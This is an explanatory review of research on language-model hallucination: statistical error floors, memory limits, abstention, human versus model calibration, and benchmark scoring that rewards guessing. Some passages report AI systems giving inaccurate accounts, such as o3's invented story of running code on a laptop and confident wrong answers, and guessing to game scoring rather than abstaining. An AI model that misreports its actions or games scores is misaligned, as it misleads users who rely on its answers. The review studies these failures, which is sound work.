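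The singleton rate matters because of an estimate Turing devised for a different problem. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. This is because those 20, and no others, would have belonged to a new species if they had been caught last. Statisticians call the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species the *missing mass*. For a language model, it is the share of future questions whose answers the training data does not contain.

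The number of birthdays seen once in training indicates how many other birthdays the model has never seen, and those unseen birthdays are the source of the errors. The model may have memorised every birthday it saw once. The supplement by Kalai and colleagues proves this by treating the answers missing from the data as if they were drawn at random after training ended. Training cannot depend on those answers, so no model can do better than chance on them.

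The theorem extends one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which found much the same floor on the hallucination rate for models that produce text without a question and cannot abstain. Despite the title, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The floor is high only for kinds of facts that often appear just once in the training data. If half of all posts about what somebody had for lunch are the only record of that lunch, a calibrated model should invent about half the lunches it describes. Publishers, libraries and authors all list articles and books, so few references should appear only once, and the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them.

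Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to what they call poor models, meaning that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Many of the invented software packages probably have the same cause, since popular packages appear in much public code. Theorem 3 sets no minimum rate for such errors, and a better model might remove them.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested this relationship experimentally. Miao and Kearns trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. When every fact appears only once, the theorem sets a minimum of 100% only for a calibrated model, and these models became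 less calibrated as the share of such facts rose. The direction of the effect agrees with the theorem, but Miao and Kearns found that its size varied too much between models and datasets to be given by a formula.

### Errors from limited memory

These minimum error rates all fall as the training data covers more of the world. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) studies a model whose training data covers every true fact. Its training is also perfect, but its memory is limited. The model gives a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each of a vast number of plausible claims, of which a random few are true.

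One way to save memory is to store a short fingerprint of each fact in place of the fact itself. Every true claim then matches its fingerprint, but a few false ones match by accident, and nothing is left in memory to tell them apart. Programmers have long used such schemes, known as Bloom filters, to check quickly whether an item belongs to a set. Guo and Li prove that the best possible use of memory has the same character, if the score for each claim is the logarithmic loss common in training. The model gives all the facts one high confidence. It gives exactly the same confidence to a share $q$ of the false claims, and zero to the rest. The memory this takes is

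$$\text{bits per fact} = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

With ten bits per fact, the model accepts 1 in 1,024 false claims as true, and each additional bit halves that share. Setting a confidence threshold for answering does not help this model, because any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts these false claims.

One of Guo and Li's experiments used 10,000 "true" numbers among all those of 13 digits. With ten bits of memory for each true number, nearly 10 billion false numbers would be indistinguishable from the true ones. The number of errors a user would see depends on which numbers they ask about. But storing the 10,000 numbers in a plain list would prevent all errors and take only about 43 bits per number, or 54 kilobytes in total. The conclusion that error-free recognition takes unlimited memory holds only as the number of possible claims grows without limit.

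A commercial model has far more than 54 kilobytes of space. Guo and Li reply that grammar, reasoning and everything else compete for the same parameters and do more to reduce the training loss, so any one family of random facts gets little space. This is plausible, but the theorem does not establish how much space a given model devotes to birthdays.

The experiments fit the theory fairly well. Small networks trained on about 15,000 random strings gave most false strings a score near zero, but gave some the same high scores as the true ones. When Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on identification numbers and on real book numbers (ISBNs), the twelve runs used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum. In all these tests, the models only had to sort true strings from false ones, which is a much narrower task than answering questions.

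A model can also forget some facts and use the freed memory to reject false claims more reliably. By Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions, a model with ten bits per fact that forgets half of the facts can reduce the share of false claims it accepts from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 4 million. The training itself would have to allow this forgetting, because a threshold added afterward would not achieve the same reduction, for the reason already given.

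### Abstention, lookup and further training

None of these theorems implies that a system must make errors if it can decline to answer. OpenAI describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have only been pretrained. Even that conclusion depends on the base model being calibrated and its training data being incomplete.

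Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not solve the problem, because Theorem 3 already accounts for such responses. A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as the training source does. But the people who wrote that text abstained when they lacked the answer, and the model may lack answers they had. For example, a model imitating obituaries may have to make up a date of birth that the original writer had at hand.

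Abstaining to avoid errors also limits what a program can answer, as Imamura shows for the computability argument. The argument concerns a formal theory of arithmetic that proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. No program that always finishes can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, whatever it does with the rest. Such a program would mechanically separate the two groups, which logicians have proved impossible. A program that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles. A program could instead search for a proof and a refutation in parallel and answer once it found either, but it would never finish on the open statements. Imamura states that the result is a worst-case limit on coverage and does not give an estimate of error rates in use.

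Research on how programs can learn to generate a language from valid examples alone finds a similar trade-off. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) examines the tension between avoiding all invalid output and being able to produce all valid output. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) concludes that a generator can make hallucination rare but cannot eliminate it while keeping its breadth, meaning the range of valid output it can produce.

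Lookup is another way to avoid the theorems, because it gives the system information that the model lacks after training. Xu and colleagues accept that their general theorem does not apply to a model with outside knowledge, and in Guo and Li's analysis external storage removes the memory limit. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database made only from the training data can help, since it keeps an exact record of information the network may have learned imprecisely. Lookup cannot find a birthday that nobody has published, so the system still has to abstain when asked for one.

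Training after pretraining can escape the statistical bounds because it can raise $\delta$. Miao and Kearns raised it deliberately by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made their models overconfident about well-learned facts. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

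Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's *innovation* as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that, under the assumptions of Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not change this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. On this view, later training reduces errors when it stops a model from making unsupported claims, and Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring of answers encourages such claims.

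The result assumes that every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, because a model that has learned to add can give a correct sum it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from rules. The theorem does not apply to the many new statements that a reasoning model produces by working them out.

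In an example from OpenAI, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 each time. One likely reason is that models receive text in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out, checked each letter and counted one D.

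## The argument that humans also err

People who expect confident wrong answers to persist often argue that humans give them too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made the comparison on the podcast StarTalk in February 2026. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Hinton prefers the word *confabulation*, the psychologists' term for false memories that people construct without meaning to deceive, and argues that confabulating makes chatbots more like people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had made a stronger claim in May 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) quotes him as saying "I suspect that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", though he added that their errors are more surprising.

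Three arguments are easy to confuse here. The first is that any intelligence makes mistakes, so models always will. The second is that models learn from human text and therefore inherit human error. The third is that people accept mistakes from doctors and colleagues, so they should accept them from models too.

### Whether every intelligence must err

Alan Turing told an audience in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* gives two reasons why no model can always be right: some things cannot be known for certain, and every model has incomplete information. OpenAI likewise accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered.

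Humans do err, but that shows only that their error rate is above zero. A pharmacist who misreads one prescription in a hundred and one who misreads one in a million are both fallible. Being fallible also doesn't mean having to give wrong answers without warning. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* proposes that models report their chance of being right, and OpenAI proposes that they abstain when uncertain. Turing similarly noted that the theorems about infallibility don't limit how much intelligence a machine can show if it doesn't claim to be infallible.

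In a stronger version of the argument, fallible agents will also tend to be overconfident. An agent that doesn't know it is missing a relevant fact has no reason to lower its confidence on that question. But it can still allow for such gaps on average. If only 70% of the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right, it can state 70% for such answers in future, although it won't know which ones are wrong.

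### How people have reduced their errors

Most people judge their own knowledge badly. In *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether drawings were by European or Asian children. The participants were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but on average gave themselves a 68% chance of being right. This fits a wider pattern that psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*, in which people are overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones.

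Weather forecasters are the standard counterexample. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied forecasters in Chicago for *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), and found that the stated chances of rain matched how often it rained quite closely. These forecasters had answered the same kind of question for years and soon learned whether they had been right. Their profession also had a way of scoring them, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier had proposed in 1950:

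$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the stated probability of rain, $o_i$ is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A dry day adds 0.81 to a forecaster's total if they said 90%, but only 0.36 if they said 60%.

Experience alone improves calibration much less. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which overconfident company managers made unprofitable mergers and learned little over time. Deliberate training works better, and the review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that it can improve the calibration of both people and models. Developers can score a model on far more questions than any forecaster ever answers, but users ask about everything, and good calibration on one subject,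 such as rain, doesn't guarantee good calibration on others.

Procedures can also reduce the errors themselves, even when the people following them are as fallible as before. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) had surgical teams in eight hospitals use a 19-item checklist to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control group. When Ontario later required its hospitals to use checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths, so the benefit probably depends on how seriously staff take the procedure.

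### What models inherit from people

Language models do inherit some of their misplaced confidence from people. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence shifted in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. It is hard to see where they could have learned this except from people. But the researchers also reduced the models' overconfidence simply by asking for the confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt.

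Models also show the hard-easy effect, but this is weaker evidence of inheritance. The 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on the easiest tests. In one test, the models guessed when a person of a given sex who had already reached a given age would die, then stated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers took the real probabilities from official life tables.

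| Required accuracy | Stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual probability rose by 82 points from the harder task to the easier one, while the stated confidence rose by only 46. Any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. People and models could therefore both show this effect without either having learned it from the other.

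The effect also varies greatly between models that all learned from human text. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, where 0 means it did not rise at all and a value near 1 means confidence hardly responded to difficulty. The six chat models averaged 0.73 and the five reasoning models 0.17, with Claude 3 Haiku at almost exactly 1 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.05. These results show that learning from people doesn't determine the size of the bias, though one task based on public life tables can't show that reasoning models are well calibrated in general.

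Models can also make errors that don't come from human errors. The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues proved applies even when the training text contains no false statements. Training can also go beyond imitation. Hinton gives the example of programs that play the board game Go. Those that learned to copy expert moves could never become much better than the experts, but later versions played against themselves, generated their own evidence about which moves worked, and far surpassed every human player. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems is somewhat similar, because the checker rewards the right answer even if most people get the problem wrong. Hinton expects models to improve further by looking for contradictions among their own beliefs.

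### Confabulation in people and in models

Hinton's comparison has much in its favour as an account of how errors arise. In his account, experience changes the strengths of connections in both brains and language models, which later use those connections to construct something plausible rather than retrieving a stored record of each event. His example is John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, who testified under oath about the Watergate meetings without knowing that tapes existed. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the recordings. He found that Dean had attributed remarks to the wrong people and placed people in meetings they had not attended, but was right about the cover-up as a whole.

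People make up reasons as well as memories. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair nearly four times as often as the leftmost, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Their explanations resemble o3's story about running code on a laptop.

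The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* (2024), objects that people rarely make things up wholesale. ChatGPT had claimed that Marcus owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. Marcus suspects that the model mixed up fragments of text, since an illustrator called Gary Oswalt once worked on a book named *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus says he has never met a person who would seriously invent such a thing, but this is only an anecdote, and patients with some forms of amnesia do invent whole episodes. Dean's case partly supports Marcus, though, because Dean had been in the room and got the gist right, whereas "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" doesn't capture even the gist of PGGB.

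Marcus also points out that different mechanisms can cause the same kind of error. Even if the mechanisms were the same, the errors would not have to be permanent. The tapes corrected Dean's account, and courts and hospitals keep written records because they can't rely on anyone's memory.

### People and models on the same questions

Amodei's remark is about rates, so testing it requires giving people and models the same questions. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ran five such studies, using the free versions of several chatbots. After each task, participants estimated how many answers they had got right. The table shows the percentage they got right, followed by the percentage they thought they had got right.

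| Task | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict American football results | 61 / 59 | 66 / 67 | 57 / 66 | not tested |
| Predict Oscar winners | 41 / 48 | 58 / 65 | 68 / 68 | not tested |
| Recognise quick sketches | 62 / 64 | 63 / 80 | 5 / 72 | not tested |
| Answer obscure trivia | 52 / 44 | 63 / 78 | 45 / 75 | 73 / 68 |
| Guess facts about one university | 52 / 56 | 54 / 76 | 56 / 67 | 64 / 68 |

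Claude Sonnet answered the trivia questions correctly more often than people did and was slightly underconfident, so Amodei's comparison holds for at least one Anthropic model on one task. By contrast, Gemini recognised about one of the twenty sketches but estimated that it had recognised fourteen, so its confidence barely reflected its inability to do the task.

The averages make the human participants look better at judging their own performance than they were, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. On the 22 trivia questions, people's estimates of their own scores were off by 3.7 questions on average, compared with 3.4 for ChatGPT and 1.4 for Sonnet. Cash and colleagues also measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet scored 0.65 on the trivia. People scored 0.79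 on the sketches but 0.50 on the trivia, so a person's expression of doubt can also tell us nothing about whether an answer is wrong.

With the sketches, people's estimates after the task were more accurate than their predictions beforehand, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's were less accurate. Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the feeling of struggling with a question, which a chatbot lacks. Their trivia study doesn't fit this explanation well, because the two Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the task and people's did not.

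Sun and colleagues found a much larger human advantage. They used a program to generate yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. People got 66% right and stated 70% confidence on average. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were about as accurate as the people, but all five models were far more overconfident. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by between 20 points, for the reasoning model o1, and 60 points, for GPT-3.5. The models' average confidence was very similar even though their accuracy differed widely.

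Most of the human advantage came from questions people were unsure about. When people were completely certain, they were right only 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. But they gave nearly 35% of their answers a 50:50 chance of being right, which is the closest a yes-or-no question allows to "I don't know". For every 10-point drop in stated confidence, accuracy fell by about 5 points for people and about 25 points for GPT-4o and o1.

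The two research groups' results conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues tested no Claude model, and Cash and colleagues also found ChatGPT clearly overconfident on three of their five tasks. All of these models are now old. More recently, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Two of them had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several others did worse than a well-calibrated random guesser would have. One person's score is a weak benchmark for humanity, but it shows that a model's confidence need not be worse than a human's.

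### Whether people should tolerate the errors

Marcus restates Hinton's position as hallucinations are "not a problem, because people hallucinate, too", but the Hinton remarks he quotes don't go that far. On StarTalk, Hinton described the result as artificial overconfidence. Amodei's comparison doesn't imply that users should accept the errors either. That inference would be poor anyway, because people license pharmacists, ask for second opinions and sue negligent surgeons rather than simply put up with human error.

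Second opinions work because different people make different mistakes. Suppose three doctors each misread 10% of scans, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then wrong on 2.8% of scans. If three copies of a program all misread the same 10% of scans, the majority is still wrong on 10%, and their agreement makes the errors look more credible. Real doctors make some of the same mistakes, so asking three of them helps less than it does in this example.

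Asking another copy of the same model provides little independent checking. When Sun and colleagues put their questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o five more times, fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each round. Asking a model to judge its own answer isn't an independent check either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that models are biased towards their own answers.

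Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. In the trivia study by Cash and colleagues, most pairs of models tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.82. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, compared 20 models and found that they largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. The models differed mainly in how readily they claimed to know an answer. When Moran and Whiting removed the questions all the models agreed on, the link between confidence and performance largely disappeared. The 104 invented package names that five models had in common are also consistent with models sharing the same weaknesses.

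People also know roughly where other people go wrong, but this knowledge transfers poorly to models. On the trivia questions, human accuracy did not correlate significantly with any model's accuracy, so a question that looks easy to a person may not be easy for the model. (This depends on the task. With the sketches, the correlation between people and ChatGPT was 0.87.) Amodei's qualification about surprising errors is therefore important. Around the time of his remark, Anthropic's lawyers had to apologise for a false citation that Claude had produced in a court filing.

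One advantage of the mismatch is that a model can often help with the questions a person finds difficult. Sun and colleagues showed participants a model's answer and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but confidence rose more. The model's overconfidence added to the participants' own, which was about 4 points at the start. Seeing the model's answer added 4.2 points, and seeing its stated confidence as well added 7.6 points, without a significant further gain in accuracy.

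## The view that scoring rewards guessing

Students often guess when they cannot answer an exam question, because a blank earns nothing and a guess might earn a mark. Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess for much the same reason. Their theorems explain why a model makes errors after pretraining, but further training could teach it to say "I don't know". They think this training falls short because developers compare models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a model that abstains loses the points it would have won by luck.

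### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right. Guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. OpenAI gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. If it answers "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, and over thousands of such questions it will score higher than a model that admits ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model believes about the answer. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

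Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the *error penalty*. The expected score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)L$$

and this is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With $L = 3$, the threshold is 75%. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points on average by answering, so it should abstain and score 0.

| Error penalty $L$ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at a 60% chance | Expected score at a 95% chance |
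|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | 0.50 |

A test can create the same incentive without penalties by giving part of a point, $t = L/(1+L)$, for abstaining. With $t = 0.75$, the model with a 60% chance earns 0.6 on average if it answers and 0.75 if it declines. (The 2025 preprint from OpenAI lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

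### What popular benchmarks reward

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) each use a single test. Nine of the ten tests covered give no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, models have to repair faults in real software, and one that reports it could not find the fault scores the same as one that submits a broken repair.

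The exception is WildBench, in which another language model rates replies to real users' requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which could include an honest "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. So even WildBench may favour guessing.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the full HELM collection has hundreds more. Some of those reward abstention. In one test of social bias, for example, the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell from the text. But the surveyed benchmarks are influential. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave results for four of them (GPQA, MMLU, SWE-bench and HLE), and OpenAI has published results for the same four.

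Separate hallucination tests already exist, but according to OpenAI, adding more may not help much because a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every major benchmark. By contrast, developers can stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly" by testing for that one habit, since dropping the word doesn't lower the model's scores on other tests.

SimpleQA shows how much the choice of score matters. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the test, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and describes the ideal model as one that doesn't attempt questions it is unsure of. But companies often quote only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. By that measure o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would reverse the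 order. An instruction to guess also reverses it, which suggests that GPT-5-mini's lower score reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

### An experiment with the rule in the prompt

Evaluations usually apply error penalties after the model has answered, so the model cannot take them into account. Kalai and colleagues propose *open-rubric* questions, which include the scoring rule in the prompt. They argue that the right penalty depends on the situation, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A model tuned for one unstated penalty will do badly under another, and no fallible model can be best under all of them. Including the penalty in the prompt lets one model adjust and do well under each. OpenAI calls this ability *behavioral calibration*. Testers can measure it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different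 confidence thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

The experiment tested which kind of scoring would give a developer a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 the researchers put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise it replied "I don't know". The researchers chose this method because it is simple, and they note that more effective ones exist.

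The table shows the average score per question, first without the filter and then with it. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| Model | Rule not stated, $L = 0$ (plain accuracy) | Rule not stated, $L = 1$ | Rule stated, $L = 0$ | Rule stated, $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
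| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The filter lowered every model's plain accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. At $L = 1$ the score is right answers minus wrong ones, so the first two columns imply that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on about 28% of questions without the filter and about 9% with it. For every 100 questions, the filter removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones. A developer who looks only at accuracy would see the loss of right answers but not the larger drop in wrong ones, although an error penalty of little more than half a point would be enough for the filter to improve the score.

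When the prompt stated the scoring rule, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73 instead of falling. With no penalty for wrong answers, the prompt told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the filter with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain therefore came from a second attempt, not from declining to answer, which makes it weaker evidence for the filter than it appears. The result does support the claim that a system told the scoring rule can guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and abstain when they are, so its caution need not lower its accuracy.

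Stating the rule also helped without the filter. At $L = 1$, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter alone helped more than the stated rule alone. With no penalty, the instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been declining many questions it could answer correctly.

### Told the stakes, the models still guessed

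The researchers also used penalties of 3 and 9, which they expressed as rewards for abstaining. At $L = 3$, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 75% and offered it 0.75 points for doing so. (A small trial that described the penalties directly gave similar results.) Without the filter, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them with a score of zero.

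If a share $a$ of a model's answers are right and each wrong answer is penalized by $L$ points, its average score per answer is $a - (1-a)L$, which is negative only when $a$ is below $L/(1+L)$. The negative scores therefore mean that each of the four models, when told to answer only if it was at least 75% likely to be right, was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered. With the 90% rule, it was right on less than 90%. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough to meet these thresholds.

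Incentives alone don't easily explain this result. If models guessed only because guessing raised their expected score, they should have stopped once the prompt made guessing lower it. Either they overestimated their chances of being right, or they didn't apply the threshold to their own estimates.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found both problems. They gave ten models hard questions from HLE, along with two other benchmarks, and varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100. The models' abstention hardly changed, and neither did the confidence they stated. An extra instruction to use that confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then calculated what each model would have scored on HLE if a simple program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence. These are some of the results, averaged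 over penalties of 10 or more and scaled for the size of the penalty:

| Model | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied by a program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The improvement in each row is how much the model lost by not acting on its own stated confidence. The remaining shortfall comes from overconfidence, because a program using well-calibrated confidence would not lose points on average. Not acting on stated confidence accounted for nearly all of GPT-5-nano's loss but just over half of Qwen3-Next's. A score just below zero isn't impressive in itself, because a system can get one by declining nearly every question.

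The same pattern appears outside HLE. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science, with stated penalties for wrong answers as high as 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages $0.9 - 0.1 \times 100 = -9.1$ points per question. Reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner did no better than the rest, and some became less accurate under the higher penalties.

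Mohamadi and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that never makes abstaining worth more than a wrong answer. In their explanation, incentives still cause the guessing, but they act earlier, during training, and leave a habit that a sentence in the prompt cannot undo. This fits the results, but confirming it requires experiments that change the training rewards, not just the prompt.

### More abstention does not mean better judgement

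A model may abstain more because of how the prompt describes abstaining rather than because of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects using 12 versions of four small open models. With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should not lower it.

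Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. In the worst case, on about 40% of the questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify.

Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, which removed the need to estimate it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. Two of the larger models did respond to the threshold, with Qwen3-14B reaching 0.46. But when Qwen3-14B answered questions itself, its abstention rate rose only 3.4 points as the threshold went from 50% to 90%. At least in these models, poor estimates of their own accuracy are not the whole problem.

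The results may not carry over to the largest models, because the models Kalai and colleagues tested usually abstained more at higher thresholds. Size may also affect scores, since one 32-billion-parameter model in Moon's study scored well above zero at the 75% threshold. The same 75% rule produced 24% abstention when Moon expressed it as point penalties, and 35% and 10% in two paraphrases, so an open-rubric score partly measures how a model responds to the rule's wording.

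It is also hard to tell from the number of abstentions whether a model declined the right questions. *I-CALM* (2026) therefore asks for a best guess after each abstention, to measure how many wrong answers the abstentions prevented and how many right ones they withheld. The filter on Gemini 3 Pro did fairly well, holding back roughly two-thirds of the wrong answers and one-seventh of the right ones. Declining questions at random would have held back the same share of each.

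### Objections to the incentive view

The idea is old. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in recognition systems in 1970, and exam boards have long deducted marks for wrong answers, as in India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that its point is about changing the main benchmarks, since adding a few separate tests would have little effect. Wu and colleagues (2025) had also already put the rule in the prompt, according to the preprint. The argument isn't wrong because it is old, but its age raises the question of why the remedy has spread so slowly.

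The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter review, suggests that companies in a competitive market have little motive to adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' flaws. The review also argues that a model can learn to say "I don't know" and still fail to recognise when it should. Penalties alone can't solve this problem, and the negative scores at $L = 3$ and $L = 9$ are some evidence that it exists.

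Another objection is that real users don't state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask about, say, a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. A company that builds a medical assistant could include a confidence threshold in the instructions sent with every question, so the ability to follow one would still be useful there. Without such instructions, the model has to judge the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this by setting penalties that suit each context and leaving them out of the prompt, though they admit that assigning harms is difficult. *UtilityBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to score decisions to answer or refuse when some errors are more serious than others.

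The claim that leaderboards drive training is harder to defend. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise scores throughout a model's development, including in their choice of data and algorithms. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. The experiment shows which scores would favour a filter, not whether developers would adopt one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly points out that their analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. Kalai and colleagues' own data also include a counterexample. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions made it less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so leaderboards evidently don't force every developer to maximise guessing.

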